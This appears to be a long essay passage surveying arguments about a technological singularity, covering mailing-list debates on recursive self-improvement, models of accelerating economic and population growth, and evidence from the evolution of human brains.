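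Vinge compared the coming change to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also compared it to the growth of an embryo into a child, a change so great that he thought it misleading to call it mere improvement. This second comparison suggests gradual change rather than a jump, because an embryo grows into a child continuously.

Finney questioned whether we would be completely ignorant of such minds. Butterflies know nothing of human society, yet they avoid us as large animals, and this serves them well. He thought people might likewise predict some simple things about minds far beyond their own.

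Hanson had lost patience by the middle of the fortnight. He complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come. Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their own disagreement in a long series of blog posts.

### Bubbles and surges

The comparison with phase transitions had reached the list before Hanson's discussion. In October 1996 Dan Clemmensen, another member, suggested that the internet might become "super-critical", so that "a single seed may precipitate a phase change". Hanson (1996) quoted the message in *Re: What is Intelligence?* to disagree with it. Clemmensen imagined a takeoff in which researchers rapidly become more powerful as more machines join the network. He said this hadn't happened yet because the network lacked critical mass,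 or perhaps some particular piece of software.

Clemmensen's comparison is closer to the physics than most later ones. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until a speck of ice makes it freeze, and Clemmensen named a quantity that might correspond to temperature, the number of connected machines. Hanson replied that machines had been joining the internet for a long time without any visible takeoff, and that expecting one beyond some unknown number looked like wishful thinking. The number of machines online has since risen from millions to billions without a takeoff of this sort, so it was probably not the critical quantity, but Clemmensen's missing software is harder to rule out.

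On 27 April 2001, J. R. Molloy (2001) briefly mentioned an "evolutionary phase transition" in *Re: Genetic transition to posthumanism*. About two weeks later, Finney (2001) developed the idea in *Phase transitions and Singularities*. Bostrom had written that humanity might be approaching a "critical phase", which made Finney think of thermodynamics. Finney apologised for free-associating and called the analogy "somewhat ill-fitting".

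Finney imagined two ways the Singularity could happen. In the first, it begins like a bubble at the bottom of a pan. A small group learns how to leave the human condition behind, and more people join by invitation or compulsion, each changing suddenly. The group then breaks away, as a bubble does, and another begins to form. In the second, humanity changes the way water becomes steam without boiling, by going around the critical point. People improve gradually, without crossing a sharp line, until they are surprised to find that they have become something else.

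Both versions lead to the same end state, so only observations made during the process could show which is right. If Finney's bubble is the better picture, changed and unchanged people should exist at the same time, with hardly anyone in between. His gradual path would produce every intermediate stage.

The bubble analogy could have gone further. Surface tension makes a bubble collapse unless something helps it form or it is already large enough to grow by itself. Similarly, a small enhanced group would fall back unless it became large or capable enough to sustain its own progress. Finney didn't say what would correspond to surface tension, so the analogy gives no critical size.

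He also did not say what would correspond to temperature and pressure, although a path round a critical point needs two such quantities. The next day Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Phase transitions and Singularities*, proposed using a species' power over the outside world and its power over its own form. The technologically advanced but recognisably human characters of traditional science fiction have great power over the world but little over their own form, while posthumans would have plenty of both. Sandberg thought that a species able to reshape itself but not its surroundings was unlikely, because changing oneself is a way of changing part of the world.

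Under this scheme a species might pass through two singularities, for example by mastering nanotechnology and only later learning to redesign its own mind. Sandberg didn't consider this very likely. He expected any such transition to be quick by evolutionary standards, since power helps to gain more power, and to end at some limit set by physical law. He also wondered whether some transitions would need a large input of work, as boiling needs heat, while others would continue on their own.

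Sandberg's variables make the analogy more definite, but both measure what a species can do, so they are closer to order parameters than to temperature and pressure. A phase diagram for minds would also have to show what increases these abilities and where they change abruptly.

The thread soon turned to religion. One member said that some of the predictions sounded like those of Christian sects that expect the end of the world. *Re: Repent, for the End of the World is near* (Samantha Atkins, 2001) quotes the exchange, in which Sandberg agreed that the resemblance irritated him. He called the doctrine that we can know nothing beyond the Singularity "an excuse for lazy thinking".

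More used the phrase "phase transition" in a dialogue with Kurzweil on Kurzweil's website, not on a mailing list. In More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, he distinguished three ideas of the Singularity. One is a horizon beyond which we can predict nothing useful, and another is a runaway of AI that leaves humans behind. The third, which More expected, is a surge, "a historically brief phase transition" from the human condition to a posthuman one without ageing and with superintelligence. The surge would be fast but continuous, and people could be at different stages of it at the same time. He thought greatly extended lifespans would probably come before superintelligence. His best guess for the date of the surge was around the middle of this century.

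More's meaning is almost the opposite of the one in physics, because his transition takes time and has intermediate stages. It is a change in the pattern of growth that ends in a difference in kind, since he thought posthuman life would be largely incomprehensible to people today. In 1998 he had written that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people. In the dialogue he added that businesses had used computers for decades before the gain in productivity became visible in the mid-1990s. Kurzweil accepted that his laws implied at least a surge, but denied that economic or cultural resistance would slow it much. He said that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the underlying trends.

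The AGI list discussed the same question in other terms. Searches of its archive have found no message that uses the phrase "phase transition".

### Mahoney's argument from complexity

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who worked on data compression, made the sceptical case on the AGI list. He asked whether a program could improve itself by understanding its own design, or only by trial and error.

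His argument uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can calculate them.

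In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that a program able to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. For any prediction program, one can construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. Generating this sequence takes only the program itself and a short instruction to do the opposite, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the program.

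Mahoney read this as proof that an agent can't predict, and so can't understand, a system more complex than itself. He concluded that self-improvement must be experimental, and therefore a form of evolution. A program can make altered copies of itself, but it has to run them to find out which are better, and some will be worse.

The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It shows that for any given predictor, some slightly more complex sequence will defeat it, but not that every more complex sequence will. Suppose a million coin tosses are followed by zeros for ever. A program that always predicts zero is far simpler than this sequence, but it is never wrong after the first million guesses. Designers also don't need to predict everything their creations will do. The programmers of a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, or they could play as well as it does, but they can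 have good reason to expect it to beat the previous version. Even if Mahoney is right that improvement requires experiments, a machine might carry them out very quickly.

Mahoney pressed the point on SL4 in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), asking whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. He wanted a simulated world in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent and judge their own progress. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which random variations survive according to a test chosen by someone else. He asked why, if nobody could build even this simple model, we should believe that humans are close to achieving recursive self-improvement.

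One of his arguments against self-improvement was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Peter de Blanc's counterexample was a machine that copies itself and adds one to the model number in the copy's memory. This produces an endless series of different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. So some copy must be more complex than the first machine, and the earliest such copy was made by a machine less complex than itself.

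The gain is tiny, though, because the billionth machine differs from the first only in the number in its memory, which takes about 30 bits to write. Thomas McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the counterexample but cited a theorem that restores most of Mahoney's limit. By the theorem, the complexity of a program's output can't exceed that of the program and its input together by more than a small constant.

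McCabe's main reply was that complexity is the wrong measure. A billion personal computers can do vastly more than one, but they are probably not enormously more complex, because a description of one covers most of what there is to describe in the others. He added that any real device receives so much complex input from its surroundings that the limit hardly matters.

I think McCabe's reply succeeds, because algorithmic complexity takes no account of how long a program runs. A short program that examined every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to make its first move. The programs that beat grandmasters are longer and play worse than this ideal, but they are far more useful because they answer in time. Denis (2008), in *Re: A model of RSI*, defined self-improvement in much this way, as finding methods that solve problems with less time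 and memory, and Mahoney's limit leaves plenty of room for such improvements.

The limit does apply to knowledge, because a program sealed off from the world can't learn facts that neither its code nor its input contains. But Mahoney's own figures for people show that it does little to restrict a system that can learn from the world. He estimated that the human genome holds about 10^7 bits of information and that the brain it builds can learn 10^9, so about 99% of what the brain can learn has to come from the outside world.

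### Testing a cleverer mind

Mahoney also argued that an agent cannot reliably recognise a more intelligent agent without being that intelligent itself. This is doubtful because some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A computer can easily multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers, but no known practical method can recover them from the product. An agent that can multiply but not factor can therefore recognise another that has learned to factor.

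Mahoney (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, considered an agent that makes a randomly altered copy of itself and plays it at chess, with the loser deleted. After many rounds the survivor should be a strong player. But he objected that a copy might cheat, or the agents might solve chess completely and have nothing left to improve. They could move on to ever larger factoring problems, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because many clever people have failed at it, so, he argued, solving such a problem shows only that the solver is a little better than they were. He also thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

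These difficulties don't rule out progress. Choosing the better of two agents requires only a test on which the better one tends to do better, and the test need not be a provably hard problem. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. However, its programmers had fixed the game and the learning method, and the program improved neither. AlphaZero is therefore better evidence against Mahoney's doubts about the test than against his doubts about recursion. His harder question was how anyone could test for an intelligence greater than that of all humanity together. Many of the tests that SL4 members had proposed, such as winning an election or making a hit film, rely on the judgement of large numbers of people.

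In September 2008 Mahoney posted a program he had written, which he described as recursively self-improving and "rather trivial", along with a draft paper defining recursive self-improvement. Denis objected that a program rewriting itself does nothing that an ordinary program couldn't do by changing its data. Mahoney agreed the next day, in a message that Denis quoted. He wrote that his own definitions did not distinguish a self-improving program from a simple program with a goal that would get better results given more time. He asked how anyone could define self-improvement meaningfully.

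His next attempt excluded any process that uses information not available at the start, which rules out machine learning, education, evolution and economic growth. Self-improvement under such conditions may well be trivial or very limited. But Good, Vinge and Kurzweil never claimed that a mind could improve itself without learning anything from the world, so this result doesn't count against the runaway they described.

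### Goertzel's shorter gap

Goertzel took the prospect of a runaway more seriously than Mahoney did, but he didn't share Kurzweil's confidence about dates. In 2007 he replied in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* to both Kurzweil's book and a critique of it by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. According to Proulx (2007), McDermott had objected that Kurzweil offered no proof that a singularity was near, that scanning a brain into a computer wouldn't explain how it thinks, and that machines couldn't keep improving themselves without limit.

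Goertzel preferred to work through several possible futures rather than predict one. These included steady progress, dead ends and several kinds of singularity, some with humans or machines in firm control. He wanted Kurzweil to attach confidence intervals to his forecasts. But he considered the Singularity a serious hypothesis and thought that human-level machines might arrive within his readers' lifetimes.

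Goertzel also proposed a route that avoided McDermott's objection about brain scans. Programmers would put learning systems into virtual worlds, for instance as talking parrots in Second Life, and thousands of human players would teach them language by talking to them. He was right that machines could learn language from large numbers of people without anyone first copying a brain, but he expected them to do it through conversation and virtual bodies, whereas the language models of the 2020s learned mostly from text that people had already written.

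Goertzel later wrote an essay with Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable once machines reach the human level. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, Goertzel (2015) wrote that he thought the gap would be significantly shorter, and agreed with Bostrom that it would more likely last years than decades. He observed that science often advances step by step until a breakthrough redirects a whole field.

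A gap of a few years would be short by historical standards but would still allow time for machines of intermediate ability. Goertzel also agreed with Bostrom that the eventual superhuman minds would differ from ours far more than Einstein's differed from a village idiot's, and that a mouse or a bacterium was a better comparison for us. That claim concerns how far intelligence can rise, which is a separate question from how suddenly it will.

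## Past changes in the growth rate of the human economy

In June 1998, three months before he organised the debate on Vinge's singularity, Hanson told the Extropians list that the world economy seemed to have grown in a sequence of exponential modes, each with its own steady doubling time (*Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson 1998). The economy was then doubling about every 15 years. If history was a guide, he wrote, a faster mode might begin within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

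### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to two million BC. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived the early ones from population. Hanson first added several exponentials together, so that each dominates once it has outgrown the slower one before it. He preferred a version with an extra parameter for each transition, which allows it to be sudden or gradual. This version needed only three exponential modes and had an average error of 1.7%.

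| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Date it became dominant | Growth of world product due to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | AD 2020 | over 580-fold by 2000 |

In this model, the change from hunting to farming is sharp, which makes sense because the two competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry is slower, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry, which in turn improved farming. In the model, the change to industry was only about half complete in 2000, which is why the economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3.

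Hanson predicted the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble earlier ones. Besides the two speed-ups in the table, he used the step from the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years, to the growth of hunting societies. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-up factors gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The date of the next mode is much less certain. If each economic mode multiplies world product by a similar amount, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other estimates fall between 2067 and 2120.

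He suggested that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size or density, or until some technology becomes cheap enough. Such a threshold is about as close as economic history comes to a phase transition, with the size of the economy as the control parameter. But human brains didn't change noticeably when farming or industry began, so growth can speed up more than a hundredfold without any jump in individual intelligence.

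Hanson tested his method by leaving out the data after 1900. The simple sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. Since 2000, the preferred model has instead overestimated growth. It implies that the economy would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled.

### The formula that ends on 13 November 2026

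In the main rival to Hanson's account of separate growth modes, the growth rate rose all along with the size of the population or the economy. Such growth follows a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite time, called a singularity.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, made this idea famous in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

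N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The fit was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the choice of day was presumably a joke. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. (The paper printed the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but its constants give 0.50.) The exponent corresponds to p = 2.01 in the growth equation used earlier, which is almost exactly the exponent in Yudkowsky's model of computers that improve themselves.

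One proposed explanation for the acceleration is that people can communicate, so a larger population can form larger coalitions and deal better with nature. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space.

| Year (1 January) | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
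| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Population growth had fallen below the rate the formula required by the late 1970s, but the population itself stayed above the formula's projection until the mid-1990s. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was then growing faster than projected, and it built up a lead of more than 10%. The required rate kept rising and reached 3.7% in 2000, when actual growth was about 1.3%.

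As late as 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. By then, growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century. A change of growth regime may therefore be well under way before it shows in the level of the quantity people are watching.

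*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would eventually have stopped the curve, but a food shortage poorly explains what happened after 1970, because people had fewer children while getting richer. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

### Hyperbolas through the whole record

Some researchers go further than von Foerster and his colleagues. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) argues that population growth was hyperbolic for 89% of that period and that the modern population explosion continued the old curve rather than being a sudden takeoff. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) extends the idea to economic output between AD 1 and 1973. In that model, output per person above subsistence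 rises with population, so total output grows roughly as the square of population.

World output also stopped following a hyperbola. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates this change to about 1950 for output and about 1963 for population. With the paper's constants, the hyperbola for output would have reached infinity in about 1979. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials. This comparison is weaker evidence for his exponential growth modes than it seems, because a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

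Which of the two readings is correct affects what we should expect next. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the fast growth of the last two centuries could come from continuous acceleration or from a fundamentally new mode of growth, and that a new mode would raise the question of whether another could follow. If acceleration was continuous, neither farming nor industry changed the growth regime, and the only clear change on record would be the slowdown of the twentieth century.

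### Roodman's model and its infinity in 2047

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model of economic growth that, unlike a plain hyperbola, allows for luck, such as a plague or the early invention of the wheel. In the model, presented in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate depends on the size of world product, with a small constant rate of decay and random shocks at every moment. Each shock changes the level from which later growth proceeds, so early good luck can bring an economic take-off forward by thousands of years.

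Roodman fitted this model to estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimated the feedback at p = 1.55, so an economy ten times larger tends to grow about three and a half times as fast. He then ran the model forward thousands of times from 2019. Half the runs reached infinity by 2047, with an uncertainty of 16 years either way, and the calculated chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data moved the median to between 2041 and 2060, while using population figures alone moved it to 2175. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* calculates that the model gives even odds of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

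The tiny probability of escape assumes that the model is right, and Roodman's tests show that the model leaves something out. For each date in the record, he refitted the model to the earlier data only and checked where the next value fell in the predicted distribution. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the values would have been spread evenly across the percentiles. I think the high values are some of the best evidence that the industrial revolution was a real change of growth regime, since even a hyperbola with random shocks doesn't fit them well. The low values since 1990 suggest that growth has departed from the old pattern again, this time by failing to accelerate.

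Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a singularity in a model as a sign of an abrupt "change of regime" in the real world, similar to a phase transition. That change can be a slowdown, as it was for population, whose growth slowed decades before the formula's critical date. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply in either direction.

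### Guesswork and small numbers

Much of the early record is informed guesswork. Roodman's world product for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. One widely used database gives a margin of error of 100% either way for population at that date. His forecast is not very sensitive to these errors. When he raised or lowered all the figures in line with their uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

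The evidence for Hanson's hunting mode is weaker, because he had only two figures from before 10,000 BC. One of them, half a million people in about 750,000 BC, is probably wrong. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area by the population density given in the original source and got 9.65 million. If that were correct, the population would have been larger then than in 10,000 BC, and the hunting mode's steady exponential growth would disappear.

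These series at least measure a definite quantity, unlike Kurzweil's milestone charts, which depend on somebody's choice of important events. But even perfect data would give Hanson only three economic modes and two speed-ups. He called his estimate of one to two weeks "remarkably precise", but we can infer little about the next ratio from two or three similar ones. His 1998 estimate had been one month to four years, so changing the data and the fitting method altered the result greatly. By December 2000 Hanson was claiming only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

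A deeper problem is that a curve can fit past growth well whatever caused it. The population formula fitted nineteen centuries of data with a typical error of 7%, then failed within a few decades because the process driving population growth had changed.

### More people, more ideas

Economists explain the long acceleration as a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and, for most of history, higher output fed more people. Ideas are especially important in this loop because any number of people can use the same one at once. A farmer can't use a plough that someone else is using, but can copy its design.

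Roodman gives an example in which an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can add four units to each input, tripling them, so output rises ninefold to 36. By the same rule, the following generation would multiply output by 49.

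A standard equation shows which step in the loop matters most:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. δ scales the rate of progress, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If L is fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. If L grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. But if better technology increases the number of researchers in proportion, L can be replaced by a multiple of A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Technology then grows toward a singularity whenever λ is larger than β.

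As parents grew richer, they had fewer children and spent more on educating each of them, so additional output no longer produced a correspondingly larger next generation. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that this makes the steady growth since about 1880 unsurprising. In models where ideas get harder to find, the population must grow just to sustain exponential economic growth, and growth accelerates only when output feeds back into population.

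The fit with history isn't perfect. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7% a year. A rising share of people working in research may have made up for slower population growth, but that share can't rise forever.

Some growth theory still gives population a central role. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth and finds that, under the usual assumptions, faster population growth raises productivity growth. If the population shrinks, technological progress has to make up for the loss of people. The theory therefore predicts slower growth, rather than another speed-up, if birth rates stay low and nothing replaces the missing researchers.

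### Machines in place of the missing people

AI might restore the broken link between output and labour, because an economy can spend extra output on computers even if higher output no longer leads to more children. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sets out the argument. Ordinarily, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If machines could do nearly all the work, more capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital, and most standard growth models would then predict explosive growth. Ord (2026) reaches a similar result for the equation above. When AI does the research, better software provides more digital labour from the same computers, so the exponent can again exceed 1.

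Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a critical value in the growth equation, p = 1, and that returns to accumulated inputs even slightly below it would prevent an explosion. This is a fair criticism of the simplest models, in which output depends on capital alone. Roodman's model is less sensitive to small changes in returns because it includes technology that improves with investment. He estimates from American data that a doubling of technology cuts the improvement from a given amount of research spending to about an eighth. His example economy would remain unstable until that figure fell to about 1/512. But his calculation assumes that the economy can produce more of every input, including labour, except natural resources. The main dispute is whether AI can replace human labour that completely.

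Automating research might also change which ideas people pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that make discoveries by combining existing ideas, which AI makes easier. In its simulation, automation at first speeds up the growth of knowledge. Past a certain level, competition leads firms to combine more similar ideas, and further automation slows growth. The result comes from assumed equations rather than measurements, but it shows that AI could do more and more of the research without restoring the old acceleration.

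World output has grown at roughly 3% a year in the mid-2020s, compared with about 5% in the 1960s. If AI has begun to make up for slower population growth, the effect is not yet visible in world output.

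## The step from apes to humans

Farming and industry transformed human life while human brains stayed much the same. To find out what happens when brains themselves improve, writers on AI have looked further back, to the evolution of humans from apes. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design and differ about threefold in size.
2. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees, including landing on the Moon.
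3. Humans achieved more because each of them has more general intelligence.
4. A modest improvement in a brain can therefore bring a very large gain in ability, and the same may hold for computers.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examines this evidence as part of a larger model of how an AI might reinvest its intelligence in improving itself. His version is more cautious than the basic argument, and he raises several of the objections himself.

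### Brains three times the size

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, and a chimpanzee's about 400. The ratio is roughly 3.4, so some authors write "three times" and others "four". Neuron counts differ by a similar factor. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

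The human figure comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who dissolve brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and count the nuclei in small samples. The figure is widely cited but uncertain. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it rests on the brains of four men, and that another group using the same method found an average of 67 billion in five elderly women. Allowing for how few brains were counted, he puts the average between 61 and 99 billion. If chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, humans have 2.2 to 3.5 times as many.

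Neuron counts support the claim that the human brain has much the same design as other primate brains. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes it as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. It is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected proportion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer.

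Some parts of the brain did grow more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites early measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex, important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. If our neocortex is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, then by these figures our prefrontal cortex is about five times the size of theirs.

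A bigger brain doesn't guarantee a cleverer animal. The African elephant's brain is about three times larger than ours and has 257 billion neurons, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*). That leaves fewer than 7 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion (*The uniqueness of the human brain*). The number of cortical neurons therefore looks like a better control parameter than brain volume.

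### What bigger brains were worth

Yudkowsky doesn't believe that enlarging an ape's brain would produce a human. If it did, he argues, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He thinks most of the difference lies in better algorithms, the methods by which the brain processes information. In the five million years between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of ours, and modern humans, these algorithms improved and the brain grew to about four times its size, not a hundred times. He counts this against models in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

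The evidence rules out less than he suggests. If every doubling of brain size added the same large amount of intelligence, two doublings could account for the whole difference between *Australopithecus* and us.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and additional thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps in its immune system. But hominid brains grew. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting because each unit of electricity buys more light. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made extra neurons more valuable, and that the benefits of thinking weren't falling off sharply.

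*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests another possible reason for the growth, which is that our ancestors overcame a shortage of energy that still limits the brains of other apes. If food became easier to obtain or digest, larger brains could have become advantageous without any improvement in algorithms. The extra neurons must still have been useful enough to justify the energy they used, so this explanation weakens the evidence for improving algorithms more than the evidence for returns on brain size.

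These returns may have shrunk since. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for brain size in our recent past. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition might explain part of that. Some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent, so intelligence does not jump just above the usual human brain size.

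The fossils show no jump in brain size either. Yudkowsky allows 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to us. With typical volumes of 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres, the brain gained about 140 cubic centimetres per million years in the earlier period and 250 in the later one. In percentage terms, the two rates are almost equal. (Early *Homo erectus* had a brain smaller than 900 cubic centimetres, and using that smaller volume would make the later growth faster.) Larger brains did not become harder to evolve, but brain size still passed through every value in between.

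Elapsed time may be a poor measure of how much selection acted on brains. Once hominids competed mainly by their wits, selection on brains probably became stronger, so progress could have sped up even if each mutation helped no more than before. Yudkowsky grants this but thinks that population genetics sets a lower limit on how much each mutation helped. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the time 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06% and the time 87,500 generations, or about two million years. Better brains would therefore be unlikely to have evolved if they had brought only minute advantages.

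However, that formula concerns reproductive success. Yudkowsky notes that a slightly cleverer individual might have had many more children if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. A small advantage in intelligence could then have produced a large advantage in fitness.

### Toddlers and apes

The third step of the argument, that our achievements come from greater general intelligence in each individual, is the hardest to test, because adult humans have spent their lives learning from other people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to reduce this problem by testing children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but couldn't yet read. They gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees and orangutans living in sanctuaries. Ten concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities,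 and six concerned social skills, such as following someone's gaze.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
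| Pointing to show where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later give children access to all of their culture's knowledge. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar contrast between children and bonobos.

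The tie on physical tasks depends partly on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the averages would be about 73% for the children and 67% for the chimpanzees. The children also did better on all three other tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, of which other people's intentions are one kind.

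Age also complicates the comparison. A child of two and a half already has a brain well over twice the size of a chimpanzee's but is far from mature, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Older children would have been closer to maturity, but they would also have had more teaching. The study is good evidence that a larger brain doesn't raise every ability equally from the start, but it can't show how far human adults would surpass adult chimpanzees if neither had learned anything from others.

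### Language and culture

Learning from others could explain the gap in achievements between apes and humans without a large gap in individual ability. Suppose each generation of a group invents ten techniques and passes on a fraction *q* of what it knows. Its stock of techniques eventually settles at 10/(1 − *q*). The group ends up with 20 techniques if half of its knowledge survives each generation, 100 if 90% survives, and 1,000 if 99% survives. A small improvement in memory or speech can therefore multiply what a group knows, even if its members are no more inventive.

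The model has a critical value if existing techniques also help people invent new ones. If each known technique leads to *b* new ones per generation, knowledge levels off when *q* + *b* is below 1 and grows exponentially when the sum is above 1. A species could approach this threshold through many slight improvements in its brain, and its knowledge would start to grow exponentially once the sum passed 1.

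The archaeological record fits this explanation well. Human brains reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, long before farming, so most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved arose after human brain size had stopped increasing.

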